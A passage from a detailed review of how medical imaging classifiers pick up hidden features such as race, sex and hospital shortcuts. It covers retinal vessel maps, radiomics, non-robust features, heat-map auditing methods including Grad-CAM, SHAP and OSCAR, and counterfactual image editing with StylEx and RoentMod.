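| 240 and above | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 10 and below | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Combining all of each baby's images raised most of these figures. For example, the AUC for identifying race from skeletons made with only pixels of 200 and above was 0.94 per baby. The test set had only 70 babies. But a second researcher divided the data differently, trained a separate network on the unaltered vessel maps and also obtained a high AUC (0.96 per baby).

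The maps in the bottom row contain only pixels to which the U-Net assigned at most a 4 percent probability of being part of a main vessel. Before binarising, these maps look completely black to a person, yet a model could identify race from them about as well as from the complete maps. Some of these faint pixels may be the blurred edges of real vessels, but many lie outside the main vessels.

Coyner and colleagues therefore suspect that the U-Net, whose training images came mostly from White babies (93 percent), traces vessels differently in darker eyes. Skeletons from the White babies' eyes tended to contain more pixels, which suggests that the U-Net found more vessels in those eyes. The team hesitated over this explanation because the U-Net receives only greyscale, contrast-adjusted photographs. That objection isn't strong, because a vessel can still stand out less against a dark background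 after the conversion.

Real differences in the vessels could also contribute. Vessel width can't be the whole explanation, because the skeletons have no widths. But the skeletons do keep the vessels' number, length and course. The photographs came from seven medical centres, and the team checked for differences in birth weight, age and disease, but not for differences between centres.

*Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging*, a 2025 study of adults in UK Biobank, is relevant to the U-Net theory because it separates the vessels from the pigment by removing the vessels instead of the pigment. Its software masks out the vessels and the optic nerve, then reduces the remaining background to a single number for its average colour. The masked area was about the same share of the image in every ethnic group, so the software evidently did not find far fewer vessels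 in darker eyes, although similar total areas could hide differences in which vessels it found. The study used a different model and applied it to adults, so its results don't rule out the U-Net theory.

A processing step meant to isolate anatomy can carry other information into its output, so investigators may not know whether a network that predicts race from a vessel map is responding to the vessels or to how the software drew them. Retraining the U-Net on equal numbers of Black and White babies would test whether its training data caused the difference, but not whether vessels are harder to detect in darker eyes.

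### Measures defined by a formula

Radiomics describes part of a scan with fixed formulas for size, shape, brightness and texture. It captures more than a count of grey values but less than the complete image. A texture measure can record how often neighbouring pixels match. In the row 10, 10, 200, 200, two of the three neighbouring pairs match, while in 10, 200, 10, 200 none do. Texture can therefore distinguish images with identical grey-value counts.

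*An Investigation into Race Bias in Random Forest Models* (2023) applied such measures to breast MRI. Models trained on 100 Black and 100 White patients and tested on equally balanced groups identified race with about 60 to 70 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Measures of the whole breast, the glandular tissue and the tumour performed similarly. The sets of measures overlapped, so this is not evidence of three separate sources of information.

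A study of pancreatic tumours, *Comparison of Radiomic Features in a Diverse Cohort of Patients* (2021), found that 30 of 135 measures were linked to race or ethnicity. A model combining the measures separated African American patients from the others with an AUC of 0.80. With only 23 African American patients and 48 others, random error alone could move that AUC by about 0.1 in either direction. The study also had more measures than patients, which makes it easy to find a combination that fits one sample of patients but fails on the next.

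Sex affects a wider range of image features. In *Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Radiomics Reveal Differential Impact of Sex* (2021), 91 percent of the measures of healthy hearts differed between men and women after adjustment for age and body size. These included all 45 measures of local uniformity, a kind of texture. A single average difference may be too small to identify one person's sex, but dozens of small differences together might be enough.

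The advantage of these measures is that an investigator knows exactly what each one calculates. If a single measure predicted race as well as a network did, it would be a strong candidate for the missing feature, although the investigator would still have to rule out the scanner as its cause. None of these results is close to what networks achieved with whole chest X-rays, but the comparison is loose because the organs and scan types differ.

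### Patterns too faint to see

Formulas capture only the patterns someone thought to define. A network can also learn non-robust features, which predict the label but mean nothing to a person, and which tiny changes to the image can reverse.

Suppose an image has 32 × 32 pixels, or 1,024. In images of class A, a fixed, irregular pattern makes some pixels two grey levels lighter and the rest two levels darker. Class B has the reverse pattern. Nobody would notice two levels out of 255 on top of a varied background. But if a model adds the values of the pixels that are lighter in class A and subtracts the rest, the pattern contributes 2,048 to the total in class A and −2,048 in class B. Changing every pixel by four levels turns one pattern into the other, and the image still looks the same.

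In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) use a similar limit to define robust and non-robust features. They consider the most damaging change to an image that alters no pixel by more than four grey levels. A feature is robust if it still indicates the correct class after that change, and non-robust if it indicates another class.

To find out whether such features are useful on their own, they ran an experiment on five public datasets, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal scans:

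1. They trained a network normally.
2. For each training image that the network classified correctly, they picked a class at random and altered the image, within the four-level limit, until the network assigned it to that class.
3. They gave the altered image the new class as its label.
4. They trained a second network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

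An X-ray that plainly shows pneumonia might now be labeled "healthy". To a radiologist, the new training set would look like ordinary X-rays with random labels. Visible signs of disease no longer help predict the labels, so a network that learned only from those signs should do no better than guessing on the real test images.

The second networks detected pneumonia on chest X-rays with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in each class) of 81.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On tissue slides, their balanced accuracy was 59.2 percent, compared with 11 percent for guessing.

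Mouton and colleagues then did the reverse and discouraged networks from using non-robust features. They used adversarial training, which penalises a network if its answer changes when an image changes slightly. They tested these networks and ordinary ones on clean images and on images with added noise, blur, compression and similar damage. The table gives balanced accuracies in percent:

| Dataset and training | Clean images | Damaged images |
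|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ordinary | 88.6 | 24.9 |
| Tissue slides, adversarial | 76.1 | 45.8 |
| Retinal scans, ordinary | 82.9 | 27.7 |
| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.6 | 60.9 |

Non-robust features seem to improve performance on clean images but also make that performance more fragile. The pneumonia data were an exception, because adversarial training did not give the best results on damaged images. All the images were 32 pixels wide and the team used a single type of network, so the size of the effect in full-resolution scans is unknown. The effect could be stronger in larger images, because they have more pixels over which to spread a faint pattern.

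These features could help explain why nobody can point to a sign of race on an X-ray, but they are unlikely to be the only reason. Fragile patterns would explain why Gichoya and colleagues' networks lost accuracy with noise and blur, but would not easily explain why the networks succeeded at other hospitals, whose images differ in many small ways. Mouton and colleagues did not test race, but their method could be applied to it directly. An investigator could alter X-rays imperceptibly until a network changed its answer about race, label each X-ray with the new answer, and train a new network on them. A high AUC on unaltered X-rays would show that invisible patterns are enough to predict race.

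A non-robust feature could be an artefact of the scanner's electronics or a real tissue difference too slight to see, and the relabelling experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Such features are also hard to locate. When Mouton and colleagues drew attribution maps for a CT slice of a kidney, the map for an adversarially trained network concentrated on relevant anatomy and stayed there after a tiny change to the image. The map for a non-robust network looked almost like noise, and the same change altered it markedly.

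## Can heat maps reveal the feature a model uses?

Masking, filtering and counting grey values all require a separate experiment for each region or property an investigator suspects. An attribution map scores every region of the image at once, and researchers usually display the scores as colours over the image, with red for the highest. The maps are quick to make and easy to view, but they reveal some kinds of shortcut much better than others.

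### How Grad-CAM makes a map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most widely used heat map methods. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers preserve the layout of the image. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each map corresponds to one pattern the network has learned, and the value in each cell shows how strongly that pattern is present in that part of the image.

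Grad-CAM turns this stack into a single heat map:

1. The researcher chooses a class, such as "enlarged heart", and runs the image through the network to get a score for that class.
2. For every cell of every feature map, the software calculates a gradient, which is how much the class score would change if the cell's value rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients across each feature map. The average, α, is that feature map's weight.
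4. It multiplies each feature map *A* by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero. The heat in a cell is therefore max(0, α₁*A*₁ + α₂*A*₂ + …).
5. It stretches the grid to the size of the image.

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with four cells each and weights of 0.5 and −0.5:

| Cell | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Weighted sum | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
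| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Only the top left cell is hot. The first pattern is also present at the bottom left, but stronger evidence against the class cancels it out there, so the heat map doesn't show it.

A heat map shows where in an image a model finds the feature it uses, but doesn't identify the feature. The model could be responding to the edge of a letter, the texture of bone or the grain of a particular scanner, and the map would look the same. If the map for a model that predicts race highlighted the collarbone, the model might be responding to the bone's shape, thickness or brightness, or to the soft tissue in front of it.

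The grid is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, it has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. They acknowledge that a map can locate a cat without showing why the network called it a tiger cat. To add detail, they combined Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, which scores individual pixels. But for a photograph of a cat and a dog, Guided Backpropagation alone produces nearly the same map whichever animal the researcher asks about.

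### Compact and diffuse features

A text marker is easy to find on a heat map because all of its influence comes from one place. Suppose a marker in one of the 196 cells adds 2 points to the score for a disease. A slightly darker exposure could also add 2 points, but with only about 0.01 coming from each cell. The model relies equally on both features, but the marker produces one bright spot while the exposure produces an almost even map, with only chance differences between cells. Software often scales the colours to each map's highest value, which can make these differences look like a pattern.

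The radiologists on Gichoya and colleagues' team saw no consistent pattern in heat maps for race. The signs of race could be spread across the X-ray, or the maps could be inaccurate. It is hard to tell which, because nobody knows what the correct map looks like. Researchers therefore test heat maps on models with a planted shortcut, where they know what the map should highlight.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

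Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the most thorough of these tests in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds from photographs. They added one of three shortcuts to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", stripes or a blurred background.

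The team then checked that each faulty model used its shortcut. They added the shortcut to images that the model had placed in other classes and measured how often it switched to the planted class. They considered a model faulty if it switched more than 85 percent of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10 percent of the time for every shortcut.

They tested four methods based on gradients, though not Grad-CAM, and compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the shortcut. Their similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. The results for hand X-rays were:

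| Method | Tag, faulty model | Tag, normal model | Blur, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The heat maps located the tag fairly well but missed the blur. Scores across the three tasks were 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag and 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. One appendix table instead lists 0.49 to 0.92 for blur on hand X-rays, but the paper's text is consistent with the lower figures.

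The middle column may be more worrying, because it shows that the maps also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. In the dog photographs, the plain gradient method matched the tag slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A likely reason is that gradient methods tend to pick out edges, and a tag's edges are sharp and bright. So a highlighted text marker is only weak evidence that the model uses it.

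An investigator who doesn't suspect a tag might also examine only images without one. On clean hand X-rays, the faulty and normal models' maps had similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. By the team's scale, the maps from the first three methods differed between the two models. But the difference would not point to a tag that isn't in the image, and most investigators have no normal model for comparison. Two normal models trained separately might also produce different maps.

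#### Whether people notice the shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, and others saw only the model's predictions. The researchers warned half of the groups that the model might rely on a shortcut.

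For the faulty model, the median rating was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had received the warning. The maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. An earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), found a similar result with a model that recognised birds and dogs by their backgrounds. The maps matched the background closely, with similarities of 0.78 to 0.98, yet users did not convincingly reject the model.

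One group in the 2022 study did reject the faulty model, giving it a median rating of 2. This group had received the warning and saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a model's output depends on a concept. The investigator has to choose the concept and supply example images, such as X-rays with hospital tags, so TCAV can only confirm an existing suspicion. The team also examined software that divides images into segments and treats each one as a possible concept. The software isolated the tag in only 25 percent of images and did not work for stripes or blur.

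The participants did not interpret X-rays, and radiologists might do better with medical images. But a radiologist would still have to recognise the highlighted area as a problem, which is difficult when the shortcut looks like ordinary anatomy.

#### Methods that do not use gradients

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, partly because they tested a wider range of methods. They trained models to detect an enlarged heart on CheXpert X-rays and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area at the bottom of the image. Each artefact appeared in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 percent of the positive images, in both the training and the test data. At 100 percent, the models' AUCs were almost 1, so the problem could not have been detected from performance alone.

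The main measure was the share of the artefact's pixels that fell within the most highlighted 10 percent of the image. If a tag covers 500 pixels and 400 of them are in that top tenth, the score is 0.8. To make sure the artefact mattered, the team used only images where adding or removing it changed the model's answer.

SHAP did best among the five methods for explaining a finished network. It hides different combinations of image patches and measures how the output changes to estimate how much each patch contributed. It was excellent at finding the tag but had difficulty with the bright lines, probably because they, unlike the tag, are too long to fit inside a patch. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation did poorly, and Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model used the artefact.

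The measure is biased towards compact artefacts. An artefact covering a fifth of the image can score at most 0.5, because no more than half of it fits into the top tenth of pixels. A change in exposure that affects the whole image would score 0.1 however accurate the map, which is also the average score for a map that highlights pixels at random.

Attri-Net, a network designed to be interpretable, performed best overall. For each disease, it generates a map of the relevant features, then applies a simple formula to that map to make the diagnosis. It was the only method that showed the bright lines in a form people could recognise. *Attri-Net* (2024) reports a later experiment in which the tag "CXR-ROOM1" was planted only in images of enlarged hearts. The tag appeared as legible text in the network's summary of that disease, and faintly in its summary of fluid in the lungs (oedema), which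 often accompanies an enlarged heart.

Readable text has an advantage over Grad-CAM because it shows the feature itself and not only its location. However, Attri-Net explains only its own predictions. An investigator who wants to know how an existing network recognises race would have to train an Attri-Net for the same task, and the new model might learn a different feature.

Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for finding shortcuts, while Adebayo and colleagues doubt that current methods work when the shortcut is unknown. These results are compatible, because both teams found gradient methods unreliable, and Sun and colleagues measured whether a map covered an artefact whose position they already knew. Sun and colleagues did not test whether someone unaware of the artefact would notice it, and they say experiments with people are still needed.

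### Comparing maps from three models

Heat maps may contain information that people cannot see. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compared explanations from models with and without a planted shortcut, and found that the explanations often contained a good deal of information about the shortcut in a form people could not perceive. A statistical comparison of many maps might therefore reveal a feature that a person looking at one map at a time would miss.

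OSCAR, which Achara and colleagues presented in December 2025, makes such a comparison to test whether a diagnostic model relies on a particular trait, such as sex. It needs three models:

- the audited model, which predicts the disease and may use the trait as a shortcut
- the trait model, which predicts the trait from the same kind of image
- the balanced model, which predicts the disease but has learned from data in which the trait does not predict it

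The software makes a heat map for each model and each test image, divides it into regions and ranks the regions by their average heat. For each model, it calculates each region's median rank across all the images. Using ranks removes differences in scale between the models' maps.

If the audited model uses the trait, its ranking should resemble the trait model's. But two models can also agree for innocent reasons, for instance because both find most of their information in the chest and little in the corners. The balanced model provides a baseline for this. OSCAR calculates a partial correlation, which measures how well the audited and trait rankings agree after accounting for what each has in common with the balanced ranking. With *A* for audited, *T* for trait and *B* for balanced, the formula is:

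shortcut score = (*r*AT − *r*AB × *r*TB) / √((1 − *r*AB²) × (1 − *r*TB²))

Suppose the correlation is 0.7 between the audited and trait rankings, 0.6 between audited and balanced, and 0.5 between trait and balanced. The numerator is 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the denominator is √(0.64 × 0.75) = 0.69, so the score is 0.58. If the correlation between the audited and trait rankings were 0.3, the numerator would be 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and so would the score. The two rankings would still be correlated, but no more than their shared similarity to the balanced ranking would predict.

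#### Results on chest X-rays and brain scans

Achara and colleagues trained a model to detect pleural effusion on 10,000 CheXpert X-rays, chosen so that 99.5 percent were either of women with an effusion or of men without one. A separate, balanced training set had 2,500 images from each combination of sex and disease. In a second experiment, they trained a model to detect Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI scans, and nearly all of the Alzheimer's scans came from men.

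On chest X-rays, the shortcut scores were 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. The score for the brain scans was 0.89. The chest models clearly had a problem, since on a balanced test set the first network was right for only 26 percent of patients in its worst group.

The score also changed with the training data, falling towards zero when the team added more women without effusions and more men with them. A probe would not have detected this change, because it predicted sex from the first network's features almost equally well when the training data were most skewed (AUC 0.92) and when they were balanced (AUC 0.91). The network encoded sex in both cases, but the OSCAR score was high only when sex was useful for predicting effusion.

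OSCAR can also show how much each region adds to the score. On photographs of faces, where the planted shortcut linked gender to hair colour, the main contributions came from the lower part of the face. On chest X-rays, they were spread across much of the image. The researchers suggest that breast tissue, which casts a broad shadow, could be partly responsible.

They also tried weakening the shortcut regions inside the trained network. For faces, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21 to 75 percent. For chest X-rays, it rose only from 26 to 30 percent in one network and fell from 35 to 33 percent in the other. OSCAR can detect a shortcut that is spread across almost the whole image, but locating it is of limited help in removing it.

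A high score shows that two models use the same regions, but they may use different features there. Fluid tends to collect in the lower chest, where the breast shadow also falls, so an effusion detector and a sex detector could both rank that area highly for different reasons. The balanced model corrects for this only to the extent that it uses the same signs of effusion as the audited model. The comparison also works only if the images are roughly aligned, since a region must contain similar anatomy in every patient. The extreme skew in the training data made the effect easy to detect. A shortcut in ordinary hospital data might produce a much smaller score.

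### Grouping images by shortcut

A model may use a shortcut in one part of the image for some patients and in another part for others, and an average over the whole dataset can hide both. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies OSCAR's calculation to each image separately, which gives one map of regions linked to the shortcut and another of regions linked to the disease. An algorithm then finds eight recurring patterns in these maps and describes each image as a mixture of them.

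The method was tested on chest X-rays, with sex as the suspected shortcut; on lymph node slides, with the hospital as the shortcut; and on photographs of moles and melanomas, with the source dataset as the shortcut. On the chest X-rays, the shortcut patterns clustered around the breast shadow and the area below the lungs, while the disease patterns highlighted the lungs. This division is plausible for a model that confuses sex with effusion.

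The groups also helped to find mistakes. For each type of network, the team measured the error rate in each group, then used these rates to pick the fifth of a new set of X-rays where errors were most likely. That fifth contained 57 percent of the errors for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, and 40 percent for a ResNet, a common convolutional network. Simply choosing the images whose maps had the least in common with the balanced model's worked slightly better, finding 61 and 43 percent. The groups are therefore more useful for showing what kinds of error a model makes than for finding the errors.

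#### Masking and suppressing the regions

If the maps are right, masking the shortcut regions should do little harm, and masking the disease regions should do a lot. The researchers divided each image into 256 squares and masked 32 of them. As a control, they masked 32 random squares outside the main shortcut regions. The table gives the changes for chest X-rays in percentage points. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy across combinations of sex and disease.

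| Network and squares masked | Change in accuracy | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, shortcut | +0.5 | −5.9 |
| ResNet, disease | −4.0 | +5.4 |
| ResNet, random | −1.5 | −5.7 |
| Transformer, shortcut | +1.1 | −7.3 |
| Transformer, disease | −11.3 | +21.4 |
| Transformer, random | −6.5 | +23.2 |

Accuracy changed as predicted, with the effect of masking random squares falling between those of masking the shortcut and masking the disease regions. The changes in the gap are less convincing, because random masking narrowed the ResNet's gap about as much as masking the shortcut did and widened the transformer's gap more than masking the disease regions did. Some of these effects may occur because the masks look unnatural.

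In a second test, the team weakened the network's internal features in shortcut regions and strengthened those in disease regions, instead of using masks. For the transformer, this narrowed the gap by 12.8 points and raised accuracy by 3.2 points. Shuffling the shortcut maps before using them to weaken features left the gap unchanged on average, which suggests that the locations mattered. Five rounds of the original adjustment narrowed the transformer's gap by 20.3 points, from 36.9 to 16.6, with almost no loss of accuracy. For the ResNet, one round narrowed the gap by only 0.1 points.

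The gap was harder to narrow for tissue slides and skin photographs. Masking the shortcut regions of the slides lowered accuracy by about 4 points and widened the gap by 8 to 10 points. Weakening the shortcut features alone did not reliably narrow the gap for either. Achara and colleagues point out that staining, colour calibration and resolution affect the entire image, so the traces of a hospital or dataset may not be confined to a region that can be suppressed. Diffuse shortcuts cause the same problem for ordinary heat maps.

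### Traits that must be named in advance

OSCAR and the grouping method both require the investigator to name the suspected trait and have a label for it on every training image, because the labels are needed to train the trait model or assemble the balanced dataset. Both methods also test one trait at a time, so they miss any shortcut that nobody recorded. The 2026 study suggests first using software to find groups of patients for whom the model makes unusually many errors, then testing whatever those patients have in common.

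The same requirement limits how well these methods can explain an unexpected capability. With race as the trait, they can test whether a pneumonia detector uses the same image regions as a network that recognises race, but they cannot identify which property of those regions reveals race. An investigator could instead audit the race network, using a recorded variable such as portable or fixed equipment as the trait. A high score would make that variable a strong candidate, but a low score would not rule out any unrecorded explanation.

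## Can edited images isolate the feature?

Heat maps show where a model finds a feature, and editing the image can help show what the feature is. A counterfactual image is a real image that software has edited to change one feature or the model's answer, while the rest stays as it was. An investigator can choose the feature, such as fluid around the lungs, and see how the model's answer changes. Or the software can search for a realistic edit that changes the answer, and people then describe what differs.

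*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) illustrates the second approach with photographs of faces that a classifier sorts into smiling and not smiling. In one example, the software changed the classifier's answer by editing the mouth into a smile. In another, it left the mouth unchanged and made a watermark more opaque, which suggests that the classifier had learned to use the watermark.

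### How StylEx searches for a feature

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied a method called StylEx to eight prediction tasks. StylEx trains an image generator to suit one particular classifier:

1. The researchers train the classifier, for example to predict race from chest X-rays.
2. They train an encoder, which compresses each image into a list of numbers, together with a generator, which turns the list back into an image. Training penalises the pair if the new image differs from the original, if another network can tell it from a real image, or if the classifier responds to it differently.
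3. The generator has 5,952 internal values that control how the image looks. The researchers discard the first 2,048, which tend to make coarse and unrealistic changes. They move each of the others up and down by four standard deviations on 1,000 images.
4. They keep a value if moving it often changes the classifier's output by more than 0.15. "Often" usually means in about 10 percent of images from both classes, or 20 percent from one. The effect must also have a consistent direction.
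5. They animate the effect of each remaining value, called an attribute, and show the animations to experts.

The main difference from an ordinary generator is the penalty for changing the classifier's response. Without that penalty, a generator can draw a convincing X-ray that lacks the subtle sign the classifier uses.

### What the expert panel concluded

Forty-two attributes passed the automatic filter. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists discussed fifteen of them:

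| Prediction and image | AUC | Change that raised the prediction | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract, outer eye | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens; dimmer reflection from the retina | Known signs |
| Low haemoglobin, outer eye | 0.79 | Fainter surface vessels | Known sign |
| | | Thicker eyeliner | Likely confounder |
| High blood sugar, outer eye | 0.70 | Paler eyelid margin | Possible new sign |
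| | | Thinner pale ring around the cornea | Likely selection effect |
| High blood pressure, retina | 0.78 | Narrower arteries | Known sign |
| Smoking, retina | 0.71 | Wider veins | Known sign |
| Male sex, retina | 0.94 | More visible vessels beneath the retina | Possible new sign or dataset effect |
| Abnormality, chest X-ray | 0.97 | Larger left heart chamber; wider centre of the chest | Known signs |
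| | | Darker image | Likely confounder |
| Black race, chest X-ray | 0.96 | More conspicuous bones | Cause unresolved |
| | | Lower collarbones; smaller upper lungs | Likely confounders |

The known signs are a useful positive control because they show that the method can recover features doctors already recognise. The eyeliner result shows that it can also expose a confounder. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, and thicker eyeliner also raised the classifier's prediction that the patient was female. Lang and colleagues could check this because they had trained the same classifier to predict sex and age.

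The effect of the ring around the cornea was harder to explain. A thicker ring lowered the prediction, even though the ring usually thickens and blood sugar tends to rise with age. The photographs came from a diabetes screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained were probably healthier than usual.

Explanations like this are hypotheses, and a panel that already knows the direction of an effect can often find one that fits. The panel expected higher collarbones to raise the prediction of Black race, because they are typical of portable X-rays and Black patients are hospitalised more often. Higher collarbones lowered it instead. The panel then noted that X-rays taken from the front, as portable ones usually are, made up a larger share of White patients' images (75.9 percent) than of Black patients' (68.9 percent). This difference fits the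 direction of the effect, but the view alone would separate the two groups with an AUC of only about 0.54, so it explains very little of the classifier's AUC of 0.96.

The conspicuous bones suggest that networks may recognise race partly from the brightness of bone. Gichoya and colleagues had evidence against this idea, because when they clipped the brightest pixels, their networks still recognised race. Both results can be right, since a network may use the brightness of bone when it is available and other features otherwise. But Lang and colleagues do not measure how much of the AUC depends on bone, and the panel discussed only three of the nine race attributes that passed the filter.

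One expert in each field chose the attributes for the panel to discuss, picking those that were clearly visible, not redundant and physiologically plausible. This saved the panel's time but favoured changes that experts could already see and explain, which is a drawback when the aim is to explain an unexpected capability. Experts could not describe some of the other changes. The filter has a similar bias, because if a classifier combines dozens of weak signals, changing any one of them may not move its output by 0.15.

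### Asking dermatologists what differs

Blinding the experts makes it harder for them to fit an explanation to the result. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues did this with edited photographs of skin in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. A journal published the article as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

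They examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions, two of them from smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained one generator on ordinary clinical photographs and another on dermoscopic ones, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. Each generator made two edits of the same photograph, one that the classifier classified as benign and one as malignant. Comparing the two edits with each other, rather than with the original, helps avoid mistaking a general side effect of the generator for something the classifier uses.

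Two dermatologists compared pairs of edits made from 92 clinical and 100 dermoscopic photographs. They did not know which edit was "malignant" or which classifier it came from. They first described the differences in their own words, and the researchers turned these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs.

The most common difference was the colour of the lesion. For every classifier, the dermatologists noted darker pigment in one image of most pairs, nearly always the malignant one. This agrees with how dermatologists judge lesions. The exception was ModelDerm, which treated darker pigment as a benign sign in dermoscopic images, a type of image it was not trained on.

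Some classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion, including its hair, texture, brown spots and pinkness. Dermatologists do not normally use these features to diagnose melanoma. A pinker background shifted DeepDerm's predictions toward benign and Scanoma's toward malignant, which suggests that the two classifiers were responding to lighting or camera settings rather than disease.

DeGrave and colleagues tested the finding about pinkness without a generator. They used a standard colour formula to shift the tint of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and recorded how each classifier's output changed. The outputs moved in the same directions as they had for the edited pairs, and the largest change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. This is strong evidence that tint affects the classifiers, because the formula changes nothing else. No comparable formula can add an irregular pigment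 pattern, so most of the other attributes were not tested this way.

Darker background skin tended to push the classifiers' predictions toward malignant, but it could represent either a darker skin tone or worse lighting. The generators may have mixed the two, so the edits cannot show which one affected the predictions.

### Adding a disease with a text prompt

StylEx and the skin study look for whatever changes a classifier's answer. A text-guided editor starts with a named feature instead. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, built one for chest X-rays from two existing programs, with no further training:

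1. The software adds random noise to a real X-ray. A setting called strength, from 0 to 1, controls how much of the original it may change.
2. RoentGen, a model that learned to draw X-rays from text descriptions using MIMIC-CXR, removes the noise step by step. A prompt such as "right upper lobe mass" steers it.
3. A second setting, guidance, controls how closely the result follows the prompt. Higher guidance often lowers image quality.

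A radiologist compared 100 combinations of the two settings on five X-rays. The team evidently chose a strength of 0.4 and a guidance of 4, although the paper lists the two numbers the other way round.

#### How realistic the edits were

The team added each of eight conditions to 100 normal X-rays, and two readers each examined 400 of the resulting images. Ninety-three percent of the images looked realistic. Six conditions appeared in 89 to 99 percent of the images that were supposed to show them. Emphysema and lung nodules appeared in only 76 and 70 percent, so the team dropped them from later tests.

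The figure for realism is probably too high. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the readers saw no real X-rays for comparison. The readers also gave no realism scores. The researchers derived the figure from optional written comments, so an image could count as realistic because a reader had not commented on it.

The edits often included a condition that nobody requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92 percent of the images with added fluid in the lungs (oedema), which is medically reasonable, but also in 35 to 50 percent of the images for every other condition.

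#### Shortcuts in existing models

Cooke and colleagues then gave the edited images to four existing X-ray models. To compare models with different scales, they converted each output to a percentile of that model's outputs for the whole dataset. In all four, adding one condition to an image raised the scores for others. Adding a lung mass raised Ark+'s scores for the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points. ElixrB was especially prone to report pneumonia and oedema, with increases of 58 to 75 points. The team concluded that the models use signs of one disease as a shortcut for another.

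That is likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain. If the software has enlarged the heart, a higher score for an enlarged heart may be correct. The team also compared edited images with untouched originals, so the models could have been reacting to traces of the editing. Running normal X-rays through the software without adding a disease would provide a control, similar to the control images in the lesion-erasure study by Gurram and colleagues.

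#### Retraining on edited images

The team trained a new model on 65,315 real X-rays from the NIH and 136,000 synthetic ones. Because an edited image might show conditions the team hadn't requested, they set the label for each such condition to the rate at which readers had seen it. Adding a disease to an image changed the new model's scores for other diseases much less than before.

In internal tests, the new model's AUCs were 3 to 19 percent higher than those of an existing model trained only on NIH images. In external tests, they were 1 to 11 percent higher for five of six conditions. However, the two models may differ in other ways, and the synthetic images brought in information from a second hospital because RoentGen was also trained on MIMIC-CXR. Training the same network on the same real images without the synthetic ones would give a fairer estimate of the gain. The new model also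 tended to miss a second disease when one was already present, because each edit had added only one disease.

### When an edit changes several things

Suppose most of the X-rays showing fluid around the lungs in an image-editing model's training data were taken with portable machines. When the editing model is asked to add fluid to an X-ray, it may also make the image look like a portable X-ray. If a diagnostic model then changes its answer, the investigator cannot tell which change caused it.

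Several studies have found this kind of side effect in MIMIC-CXR images. In *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), a standard editing method meant to change only a disease finding also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex. *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes an editor that changed the fluid around the lungs when the prompt changed only the patient's age.

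One remedy is to specify in advance which variables affect which others. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) starts from a causal graph in which age can cause fluid around the lungs, so an edit to age may correctly change the fluid too. The graph makes the assumptions explicit, but the edited images can't be used to confirm them. If the graph omits the type of X-ray machine, an edit to the disease can still change image features that come from the machine.

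Another check is to measure traits that should not have changed. Min, You and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation*, edited diseases in chest X-rays and then tested whether separate models, including the race classifier from Gichoya and colleagues, could still recognise the patients' race and age:

| Images | AUC for race | Correlation between predicted and real age |
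|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 0.996 | 0.89 |
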